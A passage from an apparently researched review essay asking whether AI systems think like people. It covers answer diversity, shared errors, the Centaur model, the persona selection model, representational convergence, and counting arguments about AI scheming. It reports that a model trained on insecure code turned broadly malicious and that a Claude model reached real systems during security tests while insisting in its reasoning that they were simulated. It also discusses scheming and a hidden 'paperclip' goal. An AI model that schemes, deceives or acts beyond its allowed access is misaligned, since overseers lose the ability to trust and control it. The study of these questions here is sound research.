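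Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that these numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two such answers typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even if they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

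Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80% of 750 metaphors for time by newer models compared it to a river. This may not show a failure of imagination, because people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and nobody had measured how often they would do so if given the same request. The team tried to measure this by paying people online to write metaphors, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

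*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 73 social scientists (13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students) on the same tasks. Both groups predicted which features of academic papers, such as the share of female authors, are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and wrote theories explaining why. In the same kind of text comparison that Jiang and colleagues used, human theories were on average 2.4 times as far from the centre of their group as AI theories were from theirs. A clustering program placed 92–100% of the AI theories in a dense core, depending on the task, but only 10–32% of the human ones.

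Some of this difference may be due to writing style. The models' explanations were two to three times as long as people's, and the software could rate long texts in one style as similar even if their ideas differ. But people's predictions, which don't depend on writing style, were also 86% more diverse than the models'.

This diversity can be useful even when it doesn't make individuals more accurate. On one task, the average person and the average model scored about the same, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Combining each group's predictions raised the people's score to 0.58 but the models' only to 0.48, because people's errors cancelled out more. On another task, the combined AI predictions scored higher, though the difference could have been due to chance.

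Models may be alike partly because many learn from overlapping text and some also learn from other models' output. But they aren't always more similar to one another than to people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an average pair of models scored 0.73 on the study's similarity measure, and the median model scored almost the same, 0.71, when compared with people.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

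If a person and an AI system both get 80% on a test, they may have failed on the same questions or on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, which is how far two test-takers agree on individual questions beyond what their accuracy predicts. They agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions on which we should expect them to agree is

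*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

If they actually agree on a share *c*<sub>obs</sub>, the error consistency is

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Suppose two test-takers each get 80 questions out of 100 right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80%, so *κ* is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A *κ* of 0 means they share only as many mistakes as chance predicts, and a *κ* of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

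Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to image recognition. In one experiment, people and neural networks had to name objects in pictures altered to combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) used the same measure for a task closer to office work, in which people and AI models searched 800 documents to answer questions. The last column of the table converts each *κ* into the number of mistakes two test-takers would share if each got 20 of 100 questions wrong.

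| Task | Who is compared | *κ* | Shared mistakes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Two test-takers with unrelated errors | 0 | 4 |
| Altered pictures | A person and a standard network, ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 5 |
| Altered pictures | Two people | 0.33 | 9 |
| Altered pictures | ResNet-50 and a brain-inspired network, CORnet-S | 0.71 | 15 |
| Searching documents | People and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 8 |
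| Searching documents | Two models with similar accuracy | about 0.43 | 11 |

On the altered pictures, the networks shared many mistakes with one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict. This was true even of CORnet-S, which researchers had designed to resemble the primate visual system. In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues found that networks trained on far more images often made mistakes more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

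In the document task, people and Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82% of the questions correctly, but the model alone missed 54 questions and the people alone missed 53. The agreement between their errors (*κ* = 0.24) is hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes two people would share on these questions. Many of the human errors seem to have come from tiredness, so two people may also miss different questions. People had the answer after their first search about half the time, compared with only 12% for Gemini 3 Pro, which depended much more on searching again.

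When language models reason about everyday events, their mistakes are more like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often got this wrong. People answered only 71% of the questions correctly. The types of question that people found hard were mostly also hard for Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google (a correlation of 0.89). The match on individual questions was more moderate.

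So whether models make the same mistakes as people depends on the task, possibly because the soup question misleads both people and models that have often read about soup and stoves together, while the document task depends more on how they search.

Models that fail on the same question also often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, although the best single model got 90% and at least one model was right on 98%. If 15 models each had an accuracy of 75% and made unrelated errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

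This may partly reflect the questions, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to include a tempting wrong option, which might have tempted most law students too. But tempting options alone don't explain why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers. If this continues, the best models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

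### A model trained to predict people

Developers can train a model directly to match human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, which included over 10 million choices that people had made. The model learned to predict what each participant would do next. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

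Even a critical response, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, accepts that Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that it also did better than those models and the original Llama on some tasks that were not in its training data. It therefore can't simply have memorised the answers.

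Critics doubt that this tells us how people think. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions to see whether Centaur would follow them. When they replaced the description of a task with "Please choose option A", Centaur still gave the answers from the original experiment, whereas most people would have chosen A. The result suggests that Centaur relied on patterns in the text other than the instructions.

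*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar objection. A model can predict a person's next choice from clues that have little to do with the task. If somebody has chosen the left-hand slot machine nine times in a row, for example, the model can predict a tenth without representing what a slot machine is or why anybody would prefer one to another.

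The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Centaur's predictions are useful despite these objections. Binz and colleagues have since used Centaur to improve simpler models that people can understand. If Centaur predicts choices in some task much better than a simple model does, the simple model must fail to account for a pattern in the choices, and researchers can revise it until it predicts nearly as well.

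But a system can predict people's answers without sharing the mechanism that produces them, just as you can learn to predict what a friend will order in a restaurant without having the same tastes. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with two computer programs that sort lists by different methods and always produce the same result. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy, so a mismatch is more informative than a match. The networks that failed on different pictures from people were almost certainly recognising objects differently, whereas a model that makes the same mistake as people on the soup question may or may not be reasoning as we do.

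### What prompts and training change

In a short game or survey, any one chatbot could pass for an unusually fair-minded person from a rich Western country, but present evidence suggests that the answers of 25 chatbots would be too alike to pass as those of 25 people. This similarity counts against the familiar-range view only if that view is also a claim about populations, because a group of minds can be very similar and still fall well inside the human range, as the models mostly do in games and questionnaires. The mistakes that networks make on altered pictures are a stronger objection, because there the networks agree with one another more than people do and hardly agree with people at all.

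These results depend on the prompt, however. Mei and colleagues found that their chatbots became more generous when they had to explain their choices or someone else would see them, as people often do. The chatbots also chose differently when asked to act as a mathematician or a legislator. A user could presumably get a chatbot to keep all the money by asking it to play a miser. So a model can produce more of the human range of choices than it shows by default.

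Making a model produce the variety of a whole population is harder. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several ways of asking for more original metaphors, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that their labelling system could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Role-playing can also introduce differences that people don't have. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing a simulated person's gender slightly changed the answers, although men and women in the human data answered alike.

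Training can make a model's answers more or less like people's. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching what people did, including their mistakes. Developers of general-purpose models mostly reward correct answers instead. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, GPT-5.2 got 87% of the everyday questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%, well above the human score of 71%, but their answers matched people's less closely than those of some weaker models. Gemma 4 12B matched people's answers best, and it got only 61% right.

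## Are language models humanlike on the inside?

A language model that answers 9,716 when asked for 347 × 28 may have done long multiplication, subtracted 2 × 347 from 30 × 347, or remembered the answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Written steps are better evidence, but the model learned what such steps look like from text written by people, so it might produce the usual ones without having followed them.

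A language model's answer sometimes contradicts its own reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the equation was correct, told the user it was wrong, and then apologised and corrected its answer.

Pierucci and colleagues recount a more serious case, which Anthropic investigated in 2026. During security tests, Claude models had reached real computer systems, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the truth clearer didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what a model believed from what it had written.

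### Signs that a system learned to copy

Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are toxic, so birds that avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. The wing pattern is a sign of poison in a monarch, but a viceroy has it because of how birds react to it. A bird that knew this couldn't infer poison from the pattern alone. It also couldn't infer that viceroys are harmless, and some may be toxic.

Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same reasoning to AI. They say a system mimics a sign if it has the sign because somebody will react to the resemblance, not because it has the trait the sign normally indicates. A toy that says "hello" is a simple example, since it doesn't intend to greet anyone. They argue that language models are mostly mimics too. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the model only to match human text. A chatbot names Sacramento as the capital of California because people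 have written that it is. If they had all written Fresno, the chatbot would say Fresno, even if the capital were still Sacramento.

A sign of pleasure can be much weaker evidence when it is copied. Suppose that when people help you, 95% of those who are pleased to do so write an enthusiastic message, and only 5% of the others do. Such a message makes the odds that the writer is pleased 19 times higher. Now suppose a company trains a chatbot to sound enthusiastic, so that it would write the message 95% of the time if it felt pleasure and 90% of the time if it felt nothing. The message then raises the odds that the chatbot feels pleasure by less than 6%.

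The mimicry argument takes away evidence that a chatbot has feelings, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot has none. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic may have the trait it appears to have, perhaps because having the trait is the easiest way to produce the signs of it. For example, the obvious way to behave for years as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. For the same reason, the argument is weaker for abilities than for feelings. A model that finds a correct proof nobody had written down must be able to find proofs, however it learned to write.

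Later training also rewards models for true answers and for completing tasks, so current models aren't pure mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober say the argument wouldn't apply to a system that learned mainly by acting in the world.

### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, at Anthropic, argue that copying human text could make a model humanlike in more than its output. They imagine a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. To predict how the story continues, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. A model that learns to predict enough text therefore acquires a huge range of personas, including those of real people, fictional characters and chatbots.

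At this stage the model has no fixed idea of what an AI assistant is like. According to the persona selection model, each answer that the developer later rewards counts as evidence about the assistant's character:

*P*(character | answer) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(answer | character)

This accounts for a result that surprised many researchers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. With some invented numbers, the formula shows how this could happen:

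| Assistant's character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw nobody asked for | Probability after one such answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 33% |
| Careless | 8% | 10% | 30% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 37% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, all three characters would write it, so writing it gives no evidence about which one the assistant is. Researchers found that training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious when the user had asked for insecure code.

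Other results fit the same pattern. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, putting the number of US states at 38. Another model was trained on written descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that responds in German, but not on any examples of its responses. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German.

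A reader commenting on a forum copy of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so the theory would also have seemed confirmed if Betley's model had stayed friendly. Marks replied that the theory predicts a rise in malicious behaviour, not that it becomes common, and that it is still quite rare in these models. A simple calculation supports Marks. If we make 60% of the characters careless and 38% honest, the malicious share still rises from 2% to 14%. The reader admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but was right that predictions made in advance would be much better evidence than explanations of known results.

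The models' internal activity provides further evidence. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* reports patterns of activity in a neural network that control its character traits. When Miles Wang and colleagues studied models that had become malicious, they found a pattern that was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how badly the model behaved. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction existed before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

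Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence could be biased. Patterns left over from learning human text may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would mostly find the old ones.

### Does a humanlike character make a humanlike mind?

The persona selection model predicts that an assistant's intentions will be humanlike, but not that its performance always will be. Language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, a mistake few educated adults would make. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a scientist gives the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any strange behaviour to the model portraying its character badly.

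The characters needn't be human either. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. Even if the theory is entirely right, it shows only that assistants stay within the range of characters people have written about. That range is familiar, but it is wider than the human range because it includes fictional machines such as the Terminator.

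Another commenter doubted that "human-like" was the right description, and bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writing would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. Both models would write a computer program in one go without getting tired, and both would start each session with no memory of the last. Someone else replied that only the model trained on human writing could predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. They may both be right, because the first comment is mostly about how a model works and the second is mostly about what it has learned.

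### The shoggoth and its rivals

If an assistant is a character, something has to produce it. AI researchers often joke that the underlying model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model is an agent with alien goals of its own, and it plays the assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe several views in between.

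| View | What has goals, besides the assistant | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | nothing, or only other characters | goals that disappear when the character does |
| Router | a simple mechanism that chooses the character | changes of character that serve a goal none of the characters has |
| Actor | another humanlike character, who plays the assistant | recognisable human motives that conflict with the assistant's |
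| Story | perhaps the plot | an assistant that goes bad in the way a character in a novel might |
| Shoggoth | the model itself | the same strange goal whichever character it plays |

For example, a company might reward a model for keeping users in conversation. The router could switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had the goal of prolonging the conversation.

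Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markers of a chat. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. The researchers take this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because an agent with its own goals would presumably still have them when it wasn't playing the assistant.

But they also found evidence that the model is more than a neutral predictor. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then pose an easy probability problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it in the user's voice, writing "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the task the assistant prefers, while the same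 model before its assistant training was typically close to 50–50.

This result counts against the strictest operating-system view, but several other views can explain it. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences. It may have learned to write stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. Or the assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's other characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations do little to decide between the views.

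A better test might use lies. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The same denial could come from the assistant, who knows about them and is lying, or from the model switching to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. A commenter suggested training a detector on the internal activity that goes with ordinary lying, then checking whether it also responds to this kind of switch. If it didn't, a model could deceive people without any of its characters being dishonest, and looking for humanlike dishonesty would miss the deception.

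The answer may also change as training changes. Neural networks have learned to play superhuman chess without any human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character. The more training of this kind a language model gets, the more it could develop goals that belong to none of its characters. Developers greatly increased such training during 2025. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their theory becoming less useful over that year, but they think it could become so in future.

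### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

Even if the characters are humanlike, the concepts behind them might not be. Each layer of a neural network turns a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. Things that the network treats as similar get similar lists. We can compare two networks by checking whether things with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other, even if one processes photographs and the other processes captions.

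In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is only the shadow of a deeper reality. Huh's team reported that larger models had representations more similar to one another's, even between vision and language models. The hypothesis resembles the idea that crows and apes think alike because they face the same problems.

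*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this agreement comes from how similarity is measured. Some measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises with the length of the lists of numbers the networks use to represent inputs, which tend to be longer in larger models. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

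To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and recorded the best match again. After many shuffles, they had a threshold *c* that scores rarely exceed by luck. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

*s*<sub>calibrated</sub> = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

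After this correction, the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but the networks still tended to place the same items close together. If two networks are each used to pick the ten photographs or captions most similar to a given one, out of a thousand, the lists would overlap by about 1% by chance. The real overlap was well above that and grew with the size of the models, although the distances between items didn't match. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things.

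Two replies followed within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison changed two things at once. The local measure used only which items were neighbours, while the global ones also depended on distances or other quantities. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links two models share. On this measure, larger models did agree more, even after the correction. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the trend, both locally and globally.

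Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) show that correcting for the selection of the best layer can remove the trend in a global measure, so they regard global convergence as an open question. The best-supported claim at present is that capable networks increasingly agree on which things are similar, but agree much less on how similar those things are. The networks are like two maps that show the same towns next to each other but have different scales in different places.

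These studies compare networks only with one another, so the networks could all be converging on a distinction that no human makes. Pierucci and colleagues mention a proposal that the features networks share are the ones most likely to match activity in human brains. If so, convergence would support the familiar-range view. But the networks learn from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so they may be converging on a human picture of the world rather than the only possible one.

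### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for internal distinctions that lack an adequate human concept. They argue for looking for them partly by counting. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible states. They define a property as any set of states, such as all states in which the third unit is on. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup> such sets, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. If every possible string of 100 characters from a 30-letter alphabet described a different property, the strings would describe only about 10<sup>148</sup> of them.

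In an idealised network with infinitely many states, some properties would have no finite description, however long. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every subset of an infinite set.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to anything with enough states. Ten light switches have as many properties as the ten-unit network, and nobody thinks light switches have concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count a property as a representation only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the model does. They say experiments are needed to find out whether trained models have any xeno-representations.

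The properties without descriptions are also irrelevant to real models. A real model is a finite file, so we can describe any distinction it makes, if only as "the texts that raise this unit's activation in layer 20 above 3". But such a description may not help anyone understand what the texts have in common.

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between locating a representation and understanding it. Researchers have located a representation if they can find the same pattern of activity in new contexts and predictably change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it. To understand it, they also have to say what it represents. A candidate xeno-representation would be one that they can reliably locate but can't satisfactorily explain. Finding a few of these in a model that we mostly understand would be compatible with Davidson's doubt that we could ever have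 good evidence for concepts completely unlike ours.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern in a model that responds to a broken promise, a musical phrase that doesn't end as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a program. "Something that overturns an expectation" nearly describes it, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Another imagined pattern makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to describe. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't identify a xeno-representation in any real model.

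Researchers have found many familiar concepts, such as truth, refusal and sentiment, inside language models. Most of their methods start with a concept the researchers already have and then look for it, so these findings are weaker evidence that models think in human concepts than they seem. Starting from known concepts is another selection effect, but it doesn't show that models also have unfamiliar ones. Models learn mostly from human writing, so we should expect them to learn human concepts first.

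People may be able to learn a concept they lack today. Nobody had the concept of a gene in 1800, for example. If researchers found a pattern in a model that they couldn't explain, they could show people hundreds of texts that activate it and hundreds that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to sort the texts correctly, they would have learned something new from the model. If they still couldn't after years of practice, that would be much better evidence that the concept is beyond human reach.

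Some kinds of training seem more likely than others to produce concepts unlike ours. In 2019, Jason Lee and colleagues took AI agents that had learned to communicate in human language and trained them further on a shared task, rewarding only success. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language, but the agents could still use them to do the task. Training like this no longer rewards agents for being understood by people, which removes one of the main reasons to expect their concepts to stay close to ours.

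## Does a large space of possible minds predict what AI will be like?

There are almost certainly far more possible minds unlike a human's than like one, so many people expect AI to be alien. Whether this tells us anything about the systems companies will build depends on how they develop them.

### Two to the trillionth power

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes). Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> possible designs. A claim about all these minds is false if there is even one exception, so it has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". A claim that at least one of them does something has just as many chances to be true.

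The large space of possible minds is a good reason to distrust claims like "any sufficiently intelligent being would be kind". But it doesn't prove them false, because some claims are true of every possible mind. For example, no mind can name the largest prime number, because there isn't one. Yudkowsky allows for this by talking only about logically consistent properties.

The argument does not show how likely a particular AI is to be alien. The number of possible designs has 301 billion digits. If only one design in 10<sup>100</sup> cared about people, the number of caring designs would still have only a hundred fewer digits. The size of the space is therefore as good a reason to think that some possible AI is kind as that some possible AI is cruel.

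Even if we knew what share of possible designs were kind, we still wouldn't know the probability of building a kind one. Nearly all strings of a thousand letters are gibberish, but pages in published books rarely are, because people write them to be read. Concluding that AI will probably be alien because most possible minds are alien requires the further assumption that building an AI is something like picking a design at random, which is not in Yudkowsky's post.

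### Strands in a large room

In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same model in slightly different colours, and placed them all in one tiny corner of a giant sphere of possible minds. Quintin Pope (2023) called this picture extremely misleading in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. When researchers describe real things by a large number of measurements, the results almost always lie along thin, tangled strands with huge empty gaps between them, rather than filling a sphere.

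Pope thinks the AI systems people can build in the near future have far fewer independent ways to vary than mind space as a whole. Similarly, a piece of string in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the distance from one end, gives any position along it.

One reason is that few learning methods work well. Researchers have tried many others, such as letting networks edit their own weights or using simulated evolution to design networks, and mostly got worse results. The most successful method combines a lot of prediction with a smaller amount of learning from rewards. Pope thinks the brain learns in much the same way, although the researchers weren't trying to copy it.

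The other reason is that developers have few sources of data to choose from. They mostly use human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope expects the data to matter more than the details of the learning method, which would make AI systems more like people than one would expect from their machinery.

Pope also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. But they chose the 40 directions in which the weights could move by first watching how the weights moved in ordinary training. The result shows that one network can learn by following a narrow path, but this is only weak evidence that different networks end up close together. Experiments that join parts of separately trained networks are more relevant because they show that the networks arrange information in similar ways,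 though they still compare networks only with one another.

AI systems could occupy very little of the space of possible minds and still be far from human minds, just as a thin string takes up little of a room but can stretch from one corner to the opposite one.

### Forty ways to differ

One reader replied that Pope's picture and Yudkowsky's are compatible. Suppose minds can vary in 40 independent ways, and humans differ from each other in only 3 of them. Humans then form a small cluster, even though 40 is tiny compared with 30 million. Human variation is evidence about only those 3 ways, not about the other 37, which would include features like being pausable.

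Suppose that in this example two minds typically differ by one unit in each way they can differ, and that all the ways count equally (a large assumption, given the problem of choosing a measure). Two people can differ in three ways, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are typically √3, or about 1.7, units apart. A mind that can differ from a person in all 40 ways is typically √40, or about 6.3, units away, nearly four times as far. Now suppose training on human text makes an AI system match people in 30 of the 37 features that people share. It can still differ from a person in 10 ways (the other seven features and the three in which people differ), so it is typically about 3.2 units away, not quite twice the distance between two people.

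Of the 37 features, Pope's argument is strongest for those that people express in writing and weakest for those that come from a model's hardware and the way people use the model. Human text contains a great deal of information about what people mean by a promise, what they find funny and how they argue. But a model doesn't acquire a body by reading about bodies, and engineers can still copy it however much it has read.

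Pope also concludes that people may be spread quite widely among the minds of the near future, because their lives give them more varied data than AI systems get. This fits the evidence that different chatbots give more similar answers than different people do. But the conclusion concerns only the features in which people vary, so it doesn't help predict what AI will be like in the features that all people share.

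### Can we count the minds that training might produce?

A more careful version of the argument is limited to systems that would do well in training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed it in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do so. So there seem to be more ways to be a schemer, and training seems more likely to produce one.

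Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Suppose we train a network to add two numbers below 10,000, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all 992 examples right. One of these functions picked at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new problem correctly. By this count, the network should memorise the examples and learn nothing about addition. In practice, networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

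The bad networks exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. These networks got almost everything right in training but did no better than chance afterwards, and their weights were often close to those of good networks.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A random straight line is drawn across a circle containing an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

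| How we pick the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a random radius, and draw the line at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle, and make it the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method is random, and the question doesn't specify which to use. "A random mind" is at least as unclear, because we could pick at random from all programs, all settings of a network's weights, or all goals, and get different results.

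Defenders of counting arguments had a good reply to the parody, which is that it counts functions when it should count settings of a program's memory. Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory. If a general rule for addition takes 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, settings contain the rule. If a list of memorised answers takes 15 bits, only 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, settings contain the list. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules and correctly predicts that networks will generalise. In the comments on the essay, the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. In a similar dispute over *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a commenter said that the researchers best known for counting arguments had never meant to count functions.

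Byrnes thinks the corrected argument still favours unwanted goals. Helpfulness is one of a very large number of things an AI could want. An AI that can scheme could have any of the other goals and still give the right answers in training, so the training examples won't rule them out. But he accepts that the number of possible goals is negligible evidence if the AI can't scheme.

Another commenter pointed out that the number of wrong answers doesn't matter much when we have good evidence. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, there are infinitely many wrong guesses about its bias, but we can be confident that its chance of heads is between about 57% and 63%. The commenter also described an experiment that trained an AI on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent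 of the training games fixed this. So an AI can learn the wrong goal from ambiguous examples, and a few better examples can correct it if somebody notices the ambiguity.

In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a critic said that friendly goals would be rare in almost any list of possibilities. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied with an example from biology. Only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist, because evolution favoured them.

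The blogger segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, also compares counting arguments about AI to creationists' calculations that a useful protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling each one from nothing, which is why the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% the same. Training also improves a network in small steps, each starting from the result of the last.

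Both examples are evidence against the claim that features rare among possible minds can't be common in practice. Neither shows that friendliness will be common, because that depends on what training favours. The number of possible minds can at most show that a humanlike feature in an AI needs a cause. Learning from people is a known cause of some of these features.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Removing one argument for a high probability doesn't justify such a low one. They also give some reasons to think scheming is hard for networks to learn, such as a tendency to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. But those are claims about how networks learn, so researchers have to test them on networks as capable as the ones they are worried about.

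### Does a different origin make AI alien?

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his argument on how AI is made rather than on the number of possible minds. He calls AI "grown more than designed" because it comes from repeating a simple adjustment a vast number of times, a process fundamentally different from the one that produced people. He concludes that we can't assume an AI will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would.

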